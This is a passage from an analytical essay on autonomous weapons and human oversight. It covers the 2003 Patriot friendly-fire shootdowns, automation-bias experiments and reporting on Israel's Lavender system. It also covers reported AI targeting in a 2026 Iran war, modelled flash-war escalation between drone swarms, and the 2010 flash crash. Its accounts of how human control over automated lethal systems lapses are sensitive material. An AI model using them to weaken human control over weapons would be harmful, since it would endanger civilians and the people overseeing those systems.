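| HARM missile, about four and a half minutes of flight | A person, before launch | Hit one wrong object near the intended radar |
| Harpy loitering munition, more than two and a half hours | The weapon | Hit one wrong object anywhere in a wide area |
| Reusable drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | A person, for each attack | Hit one wrong object before the operator withholds further approval |
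| Reusable drone that doesn't ask (hypothetical) | The weapon | Attack wrong objects until it runs out of ammunition |

According to Scharre, a person in the loop may not prevent the first wrong attack, because they may learn of the fault only when the missile lands in the wrong place. They can then refuse to approve another attack. He adds in a footnote that this protection depends on the operator having enough information for the approval to be more than a formality.

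The operator also needs time to work out what has gone wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and its warning light failed. The staff, working in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, took two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open valve. They were fully able to intervene during that time, but some of the actions they took were wrong.

### Why copies of one program fail together

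Two hundred drones running the same program share its mistakes, so if one has a flaw that makes it fire on ambulances, the others probably have it too. Scharre considers this a major difference between autonomous weapons and soldiers. A soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment.

In a hypothetical example, an army launches 200 drones that each attack six times an hour. Two per cent of the attacks hit something the commander didn't mean to attack. Supervisors take 15 minutes to notice the problem and halt the whole force.

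wrong attacks = weapons × attacks per hour × error rate × hours until halted

200 × 6 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 6

The drones make 300 attacks in that time, six of them wrong. Halving either the delay or the error rate would halve the number of wrong attacks. If jamming prevents anyone from halting the drones for two and a half hours, that number rises to 60, unless the drones run out of ammunition first, which is one reason to limit how much they carry.

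But six is an average, and the risk depends heavily on how the mistakes are spread. If each attack goes wrong independently of the others, nearly every mission will produce between one and twelve wrong attacks, and commanders will soon know roughly what to expect.

Now suppose that the program is flawless except that it always mistakes one model of bus for a missile launcher. In 49 out of 50 missions, the drones never meet such a bus and make no wrong attacks. In the fiftieth, they fly over a city's evacuation and find only those buses, so all 300 of their attacks are wrong. The average over the 50 missions is still six wrong attacks per mission.

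The army could easily miss this problem in trials. If it flew 30 test missions under the same odds, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of never encountering the buses and so reporting a perfect record. A disaster of this kind is at least easy to notice, whereas six mistakes scattered among 294 good attacks might never attract attention. If supervisors saw the first buses burning and halted the force within three minutes, they would cut the wrong attacks from 300 to 60.

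Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours, and one person can repeat a mistake. *The First AI War*, a commentary from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down three American F-15Es by mistake on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Scharre's contrast still seems right for soldiers who judge a situation for themselves, but it is much weaker for soldiers who approve what a program proposes. If 200 operators all accept the label "missile launcher", having many people decide does not protect the passengers on the buses.

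### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three people. The two shootdowns are among the best-documented cases of people failing to stop an automated weapon, although the full investigations are classified. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each shot (a human in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop).

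The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them on their screen.

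The battery then sent a coded radio query known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The British inquiry traced the wrong classification to the criteria the computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had written them to cover the many different models found around the world. The criteria were based partly on flight path, and an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. In this respect the software worked as its designers intended, and the fault was in the criteria they had chosen.

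Several other safeguards failed that night. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated. It does not mean that the machine acted alone.)

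The inquiry also found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, because the aircraft's flight path would have changed as it descended and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

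After this, commanders wanted another check before any missile was launched. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot in the heat of the moment, so the first available launcher fired by itself. Hawley says there was no ballistic missile, only a false track caused by radar interference. The Patriot missile switched on its own seeker as it neared its target's expected position, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead,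 and killed the pilot.

Central Command gave a different account. According to its summary, in a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, and the headquarters then marked the jet's flight path as a missile track. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, as saying that the crews saw some tracks that corresponded to nothing and others that were friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles, so both versions are plausible. Engineers would need a better classifier to prevent the error Central Command described, and protection against interference to prevent the other. In both versions, an officer gave an order without understanding what the machine would do in response.

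The standby safeguard was meant to put a person back in control, but it contributed to the second death by giving an ordinary-sounding order the effect of a command to fire.

### What the investigators concluded

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties. The panel blamed the shootdowns on complex chains of events and named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly.

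A weapon's error rate per attack depends on the ratio of real targets to innocent objects as well as on its software. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. American Patriot batteries shot down two of these aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But the batteries engaged only nine missiles, so the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets they fired at. Had the batteries engaged 90 missiles instead, the same two mistakes would have been only about 2 per cent. An army that measures the error rate on a range full of targets will therefore underestimate it for a battlefield with few.

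The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment for the Army, made a similar recommendation but focused more on why operators had made so little use of the control they had. Operational tests had shown years earlier that Patriot misclassified aircraft. The developers didn't fully fix the problem, and training never covered it. Crews drilled routines until they could perform them quickly, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army also acknowledged, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

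Hawley did not consider the operators the root of the problem, since they had done what the Army taught them. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley disagreed and thought the board was judging with hindsight.

By 2017 Hawley doubted that better training would be enough. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. A general at the Army's air defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the operator has to work out what is happening, decide whether the computer has misread it, and act. Hawley wrote that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably, and that with a badly trained crew such a weapon is in effect fully automated.

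The Defense Science Board's remedy of more human control helps only if people can exercise that control, and Hawley presents evidence that they often can't when missiles arrive so fast. He still supports automatic fire against a mass missile attack, where a crew approving each shot would be overwhelmed. But he wants users to assume the system can be wrong and to train on hard and confusing cases.

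The case also bears on whether such accidents can be avoided. Scharre relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in too many ways to foresee, and where one fault leads to the next faster than people can react. *Machine Failing* objects that the theory draws attention away from design. According to one study it cites, 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation are made while engineers are still developing the concept. The soldiers who will use the software usually see it much later, when changing it is expensive. Hawley recalled that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

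The Patriot shootdowns fit that objection better than they fit Perrow's theory. The Army knew about the misclassifications and the poor IFF, and Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. Much of this was therefore avoidable, even though nobody could have predicted that this Tornado would lose its IFF that night. But a crew with one minute left was in a poor position to avoid it.

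Scharre also describes a case in which human judgment worked. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov's reason for doubt came from outside the machine, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol, an unanswered query and only an indirect radio link to headquarters.

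### Experiments on automation bias

Investigators described the Patriot crews' behavior as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A handful of accidents can't show how common this is, because nobody investigates cases in which an operator correctly overruled the computer.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could receive a recommendation and then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI system, and how thoroughly they said the source had been tested.

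People who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how confident people were in their own ability.

The experiment has two advantages over the Patriot investigations. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so they could compare what people did with and without it, and a pattern that holds across nine countries is unlikely to come from one army's culture. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures on a screen, with no crew, commander or apparent incoming missile.

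Those differences could help or hinder trained crews. Crews know their equipment, which should help, but they also follow drills, and the Patriot crews were drilled to trust the computer. Someone can understand AI in general without knowing that a particular radar confuses descending aircraft with missiles. A soldier with a short course on a new system might trust it too much, like the people in the experiment who knew a little, but that is a guess, since Horowitz and Kahn didn't test soldiers.

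An experiment that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024 came closer to the decision to kill. Participants identified targets in simulated drone strikes and then heard a robot's opinion, which was actually random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds more than half the time. These participants were civilians too, so the experiment doesn't show whether military training would protect against this influence.

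Researchers have more often studied military personnel's attitudes than their behavior. In survey experiments at American war colleges, Paul Lushenko asked officers how far they would trust AI-enabled weapons under different kinds of human oversight. An officer may sincerely say that he would check a machine's output, but fail to do so when he is tired and has only a minute to decide.

Patriot's later tests give more direct evidence on trained crews. After 2003 the Army told crews that the system could be wrong, taught them how to query its classifications and added incidents like the shootdowns to their training. Hawley reported in 2017 that the same sort of mistake still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no rates, and the tests had no comparison group, so they can't show how much the new training helped. They do show that the problem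 persisted after two fatal accidents and some retraining.

### Lavender, and approval in twenty seconds

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be coming. People who approve targets from a list usually face no such deadline and can in principle take hours. Whether they do depends on how many targets the software produces and how many their commanders want to strike.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a program that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army approved it for general use after staff checked a sample by hand and found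 it right about 90 per cent of the time.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People set that limit, and it would have applied even if the program had made no errors.

If the figures are right, the officers' check could have caught few of the errors. A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people means 3,700 were wrongly marked. Most of them would presumably have been men, for example civilians whose communication patterns resembled a militant's, so officers who checked only a target's sex would approve nearly all of them. The system would have a "human in the loop", but the officers' approval would leave the program's error rate almost unchanged.

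The army rejected this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

The two sides may partly be describing the same software, since a database that ranks people can be used as a list of targets, but their accounts of what the analysts did can't be reconciled. The officers' testimony is detailed, and several describe similar practices, but they are anonymous and outsiders haven't seen the logs that would show how long each approval took. The army's reply describes what its rules require but doesn't show how its staff applied them under pressure. The reporting gives good reason to suspect that approvals became a formality,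 but it doesn't prove how often they did.

Lavender is a decision-support system, so even by the officers' account it isn't an autonomous weapon. But a rule requiring human approval of every attack would not have prevented what they describe. The rule would also have to require that the person approving each attack has enough time and information to assess the target.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

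The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. IDSA, citing press reports, says that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir and integrated with Anthropic's language model Claude. The software reportedly sorted through satellite images and other intelligence, helped find targets and put them in order of priority. IDSA also says that the United States carried out almost 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 5,500 in the first ten days.

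Nine hundred strikes in 12 hours is one every 48 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people can work at once. If each strike needed 20 minutes of review, 25 people working without a break could have handled all 900 in that time. Planners may also have approved many of the targets long before the war. IDSA itself says that Israel had spent years collecting data from hacked cameras in Tehran.

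IDSA nevertheless concludes that such a compressed process leaves operators little opportunity to verify anything. This may well be true, particularly for targets found after the war began, but the commentary doesn't give the two figures needed to establish it: the time between the software's recommendation and the approval, and the share of recommendations that people rejected. A rejection rate close to zero would be worrying, though it could also mean that the software was very accurate.

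The commentary also describes American LUCAS attack drones, which cost $35,000 each, as capable of autonomous and swarm manoeuvres. A drone can fly autonomously without choosing its own targets, so this description alone doesn't show that they are autonomous weapons.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile reportedly struck near the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. IDSA reports more than 170 casualties, most of them children under 12. The school was close to a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

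IDSA writes that AI-driven target identification "likely" failed to recognise the school as a separate building because the system's information dated from 2016. It cites no official finding, no record of what any program recommended and no witness from the targeting staff. According to the headline of one report in its footnotes, the school was likely targeted deliberately, which would be a very different explanation.

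Nobody has established that AI had any role in the strike on the school. The reported use of Maven and Claude in the campaign doesn't show that either program handled this target. The old information isn't evidence of AI use either, since a human analyst using a 2016 map could make the same mistake. Software may also have proposed the site and a person approved it without checking the date. The targeting records would show who or what proposed the coordinates, how old the images were, and how long the person who approved the strike looked at them.

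## How opposing autonomous forces could escalate faster than people can intervene

The Patriot accidents and the reported errors in Gaza involved one side's systems and the people in charge of them. If both sides have weapons that react automatically, fighting could break out or escalate, in the extreme case into a flash war, even when every weapon does what its designers intended.

### How two working systems could start a war

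*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a severe crisis between two hostile states whose swarms of autonomous drones are close to each other. A radio link can delay an order by a few seconds, and people need minutes to think. The enemy could destroy a swarm that waits that long, so each side programs its drones to evade or fire back within a fraction of a second.

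Then one swarm picks up a false sign of attack, because its software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, an enemy drone turns suddenly, or a part malfunctions. The swarm fires, and the other swarm detects a real attack and fires back. The first swarm is now under real attack too, so it fires again.

Each state can test its own swarm, but it can't test how that swarm would interact with an opponent's, because the outcome depends on both programs. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let outsiders inspect its weapons software. An inspection would be of little use anyway, since the owner could change the software minutes later. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, adds that this secrecy leads governments to assume the worst about each other's systems. Programmers who expect an aggressive opponent have a reason to make their own drones quicker to fire.

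Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A government can tell an officer to defend himself but not to start a war, and trust him to work out what that means when a foreign patrol boat comes too close. Programmers have to turn the same instruction into conditions for firing before anyone knows what the boat will do. Scharre concedes that software may one day handle such instructions well, but he thinks a lot of autonomy in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make escalation more likely.

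He thinks it will be several decades before armies fight at machine speed along whole front lines. By then, he suggests, commanders might be like coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general plan but can't intervene in a particular exchange.

### The loop in numbers

In an invented example, each attack draws a response r times its size ten seconds later, and people need five minutes to halt the exchange. That leaves time for 30 responses.

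force after n responses = force of the first attack × rⁿ

| r | After 1 minute | After 2.5 minutes | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.8 times | 51 times | about 2,600 times |
| 1.1 | 1.8 times | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.9 | 53% | 21% | 4% |

The exchange dies down without intervention if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, the final force depends heavily on how soon people can step in. At r = 1.3, halving the delay cuts the final force from 2,600 times the first attack to 51 times. By comparison, when 200 drones share a fault but nobody is reacting to them, halting them in half the time only halves the number of wrong attacks.

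A value of 1.3 could come from a sensible design. Suppose a swarm defends itself with interceptor drones that hit three times out of four. It has to launch an average of 1.33 interceptors to destroy each incoming drone. If the other side's software can't distinguish interceptors from attack drones, it counts 1.33 new attackers for every drone its side sent and launches its own interceptors at them.

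The two sides may follow different rules. If a restrained side responds with 0.8 times the force it faces and the other responds with twice the force it faces, the force grows by a factor of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 over each pair of responses. After 30 responses, it is about 1,150 times the original. The restrained side would have seen nothing wrong in its own trials. It could have made the loop die out by responding with less than half the force it faced, but it would have needed to know the other side's multiplier to set that limit.

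The number of weapons within reach limits how far the exchange can escalate. If the first attack is a single drone and each side has 200 nearby, both sides run out after about three minutes at r = 1.3, having launched 400 drones between them. The force stays far below 2,600 times the first attack. Governments can therefore limit the worst case without knowing r, by limiting how many weapons they place close to the enemy with permission to fire automatically. This limit is less reassuring if those weapons include missiles on warships.

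Distance can also slow escalation. A drone flying at 300 km/h needs two minutes to cover ten kilometres. If each side responds only when the other's drones arrive, each can respond twice in five minutes, and at r = 1.3 the force grows by just 69 per cent. But if software responds to launches instead, both sides could launch everything within three minutes and still have most of their drones in the air. People could call those drones back if the drones had a working radio link, but the ones best suited to heavy jamming don't.

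### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Interacting programs have caused similar escalation in commerce. Altmann and Sauer mention an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. The price took weeks to climb, so either seller had plenty of time to do so before it became absurd.

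The US stock-market crash of 2010, often called the flash crash, was much faster. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces most of the report's summary.

Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. (An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.) The company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least that size, the company had placed some orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and the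 first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, probably bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large amounts, so between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had built up. Trading volume rose, which made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price fell by another 1.7 per cent.

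At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders can still place, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but the exchange doesn't carry any out. The exchange then holds an auction to set a new starting price, as it does at the start of each trading day.

When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2.51, so the price began to recover without anyone stopping the original seller. The pause very probably helped, because the price stopped falling then and more buyers came forward during it, but we can't tell from a single case whether the price would have turned a few seconds later anyway.

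A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data was real. Some firms returned cautiously and others left the market. Those that went back to trading by hand couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. With so few buyers and sellers left, some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchange's pause, which applied to everyone in the futures market, seems to have calmed it, but the firms' separate pauses left the share market with even fewer buyers.

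The main share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell by another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered to close about 3 per cent down. Preliminary figures from SEC and CFTC (2010) put the Dow Jones index 9.16 per cent down at its lowest point. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a fall of more than 9 per cent in five minutes, but almost half of that fall had happened earlier in the day.

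Kirilenko and colleagues also had records that identified the account behind each E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. This supports the part of the flash-war argument that sounds least likely, that systems can produce a disaster together while each behaves normally. The study isn't fully independent of the official findings, though, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of it.

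### What carries over to war

The fund's program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when much of the trading was a reaction to its own selling. A swarm could similarly mistake a burst of enemy activity for preparation for an attack when the enemy was only reacting to the swarm. The crash also began on a day when traders were already nervous, just as the flash-war scenario begins in a political crisis.

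Nobody, however, can pause two opposing armies at once. E-Mini futures trade on a single exchange, which could stop every buyer and seller at the same moment. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out that the exchange triggers the pause, not individual traders. Foreign Policy (2018) also warned that battlefields lack such fail-safes. An army that paused alone would leave its drones exposed to an enemy that hadn't, so governments that wanted a military equivalent would have to agree on it beforehand and trust each other's weapons to stop.

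The damage from fighting is also permanent. After the market closed, the exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their earlier levels. Share prices could recover within 20 minutes because the companies themselves had barely changed. But after an exchange of fire, both governments have lost weapons and perhaps sailors or soldiers, and the side that fired on a false alarm now has a real attack to respond to.

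Two other differences make a runaway exchange less likely in war. Traders can resell a contract repeatedly, and they did so thousands of times in 14 seconds, but an attack drone explodes only once and then has to be replaced. Drones and missiles also take time to reach their targets, while a sell order arrives almost immediately. A physical exchange would therefore tend to be slower than the crash, and it would die down as weapons ran low.

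These physical limits hardly apply to jamming and cyberattacks, which are fast and use no ammunition. They kill few people directly, but a jammer that blinds a radar or cuts a swarm's radio link could easily look like the first step of an attack, and it could trigger lethal weapons.

### Why sceptics doubt that it would become a war

Even if two swarms destroyed each other in minutes, a war might not follow, because a war between states takes many further decisions. Leaders have to send more forces, choose targets in the other country and approve strikes on them. If 400 drones fell into a strait one afternoon, both governments could call it an accident and talk by phone that evening.

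The Cold War offers some support for this view. Altmann and Sauer recall that the United States and the Soviet Union both received several false warnings of nuclear attack. Petrov dismissed one in 1983, and another came from a training tape that someone had accidentally fed into a warning system. In all these cases people checked, found the mistake and held back. If officers could hold back when a computer reported nuclear missiles, leaders might well do so after losing some drones.

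But those officers had time to check before either side had attacked. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, and Moscow and Washington set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a flash war, the checking would start after both sides had attacked. Leaders could establish that the first alarm was false and still face dead sailors and demands for retaliation. They might still hold back, so the sceptics are right that an automatic exchange of fire doesn't make a full war inevitable. The flash-war argument is more convincing as an account of how a crisis could suddenly get much worse.

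The sceptics can also argue that commanders won't want weapons they can't predict. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban, partly agree. They accept that armed forces have a reason to keep people involved, because autonomous weapons could fire on their own side faster than anyone could stop them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior American officers commonly say they want a human in the loop.

Armed forces' actions are better evidence than officers' statements. According to Scharre, countries have had air and missile defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s but haven't used those modes widely in combat. This may reflect commanders' caution, but it may also mean that crews seldom faced attacks too fast for them to handle.

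Fear of friendly fire gives only limited protection against escalation. A commander whose drones kill his own soldiers will quickly get rid of the drones or supervise them more closely. But a swarm that reliably spares its own side could pass every trial and still overreact to an enemy swarm, because nobody could include the enemy's swarm in the trials. The commander's caution would help only if it also covered how his swarm reacts to the enemy.

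The loop also requires both sides to have autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge. In the numerical example, a side that never responds automatically has a multiplier of zero, so the exchange stops after the first attack until people decide what to do. One country could therefore prevent a flash war by itself if it were willing to accept the losses from that first attack.

### How competition for speed could override caution

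Few commanders would accept those losses if they thought the losses would decide the battle. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except against things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete. Scharre also quotes him asking how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

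Work's problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law uses the dilemma to explain why software built to win a battle might escalate it. The dilemma also fits a race for speed, since two governments may both prefer a world in which people approve every attack, but each fears being the only one that waits for approval.

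This reply to the sceptics depends on the faster side winning even if its decisions are worse. If approval takes 20 seconds, a crew that needs it could not respond to a drone 12 seconds away before it hit. In a planned strike on a bridge, with drones that fly for ten minutes, the same 20 seconds would add only about 3 per cent to the time. An army that removed human approval from the bridge strike would gain very little speed and take on the full risk of hitting the wrong target.

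The pressure to let weapons act without human control should therefore be strong in close-range defence and in fights between swarms, and weak in most planned attacks. The flash-war scenario involves two swarms at close range, where that pressure is strong. Armed forces could keep people in charge of nearly all their attacks and still have autonomous weapons fighting each other with no one in charge where their forces meet.

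Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces can choose how to use a new technology, and that using it well usually matters more than having it first. He also expects them to copy whatever works in combat, even if they are uncomfortable with it. In Ukraine, jamming has so far been a stronger reason than speed to operate drones without a radio link. But a supervisor may still be unable to reach a drone built to survive jamming when opposing systems start escalating against each other.

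### How little direct evidence there is

Altmann and Sauer take their examples of runaway reactions from markets and their false alarms from nuclear warning systems. They also describe a Pentagon trial in October 2016 in which 103 small Perdix drones made collective decisions and adjusted their formation, but they mention no opposing swarm. Nine years after their article, Garcia warned of wars at "algorithmic speed" and of escalation that people start but can't control. She offers no measurements either, and writes mostly about decision-support systems.

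Most of the combat record involves automation on only one side. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, which had no automatic weapons that fired back. No account of the known Ukrainian and Russian cases describes one side's autonomous weapons reacting to the other's. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine didn't really cooperate with one another. If both armies deployed automatic sentry drones like those The Fourth Law hopes to build, they could produce the first regular encounters between opposing autonomous weapons.

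Wargames with human players and simulations with language models provide evidence about how leaders and their advisers decide, but not about how strongly one swarm's control software would react to another's. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law urged the Pentagon's AI office to develop simulations of escalation and use them to test ways of stopping it, so the center evidently thought much of that work remained. Armed forces may have run two-sided trials and kept the results secret.

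Without seeing its enemy's software, an army could test its swarm against many invented opponents, including some far more aggressive than it expects, and count how many further launches each launch triggers. This would identify the kinds of opponent whose responses, combined with the army's own rules, would lead to more and more launches. The army still wouldn't know which kind it will face, and the enemy could change its software shortly before a battle.

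## How autonomous forces change leaders' decisions to attack or hold back

If two drone swarms destroyed each other over a strait, leaders would still have to decide whether to go to war. A government with uncrewed forces may be quicker to use force because it puts none of its own people at risk. It could also find it easier not to retaliate when an enemy destroys one of its machines, because nobody has died.

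### Why the two effects don't cancel out

The first effect is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when you don't bear all the consequences. A president who sends a crewed plane along a hostile coast risks pilots being killed or shown on television as prisoners, whereas sending a drone mostly risks money. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) summarises research finding that American presidents, security officials and the public are all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. This doesn't mean they are more willing to start a war, since someone who would send a drone to photograph an air base may not want to bomb it.

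Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, argued in a talk titled *Game of Drones* that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense. In his later book, quoted by Space Daily, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that governments get more options between doing nothing and risking a pilot.

Whether this makes war more or less likely depends on the number of incidents (n) and the chance that each one leads to war (p).

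chance of at least one war = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose two rivals have ten serious incidents a decade involving crewed aircraft, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war is 40 per cent. If drones reduce the risk per incident to 1 per cent but there are four times as many incidents, the chance falls to 33 per cent. With six times as many, it rises to 45 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that restraint after each incident isn't enough to make war less likely overall. The risk per incident may also rise. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones.

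### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Lin-Greenberg tested the second effect on 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team played the planning staff at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was flying over a neighbouring US ally when it was hit, and the wreckage fell in Katunia.

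He randomly assigned the teams to two versions of this scenario. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed MC-12, and all four people on board died. The versions were otherwise identical.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an Army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. A player on one of these teams suggested sending Katunia a bill, and his team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The drone teams proposed milder measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

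Anger was part of the explanation, but the teams talked mostly about preventing further attacks and about how a weak response would look. The drone teams worried about this more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and one threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

Seven teams is a tiny sample. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that those three would be the same three that lost a crew. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the games can't show how large the effect is or whether other people would react the same way.

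Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if nobody dies.

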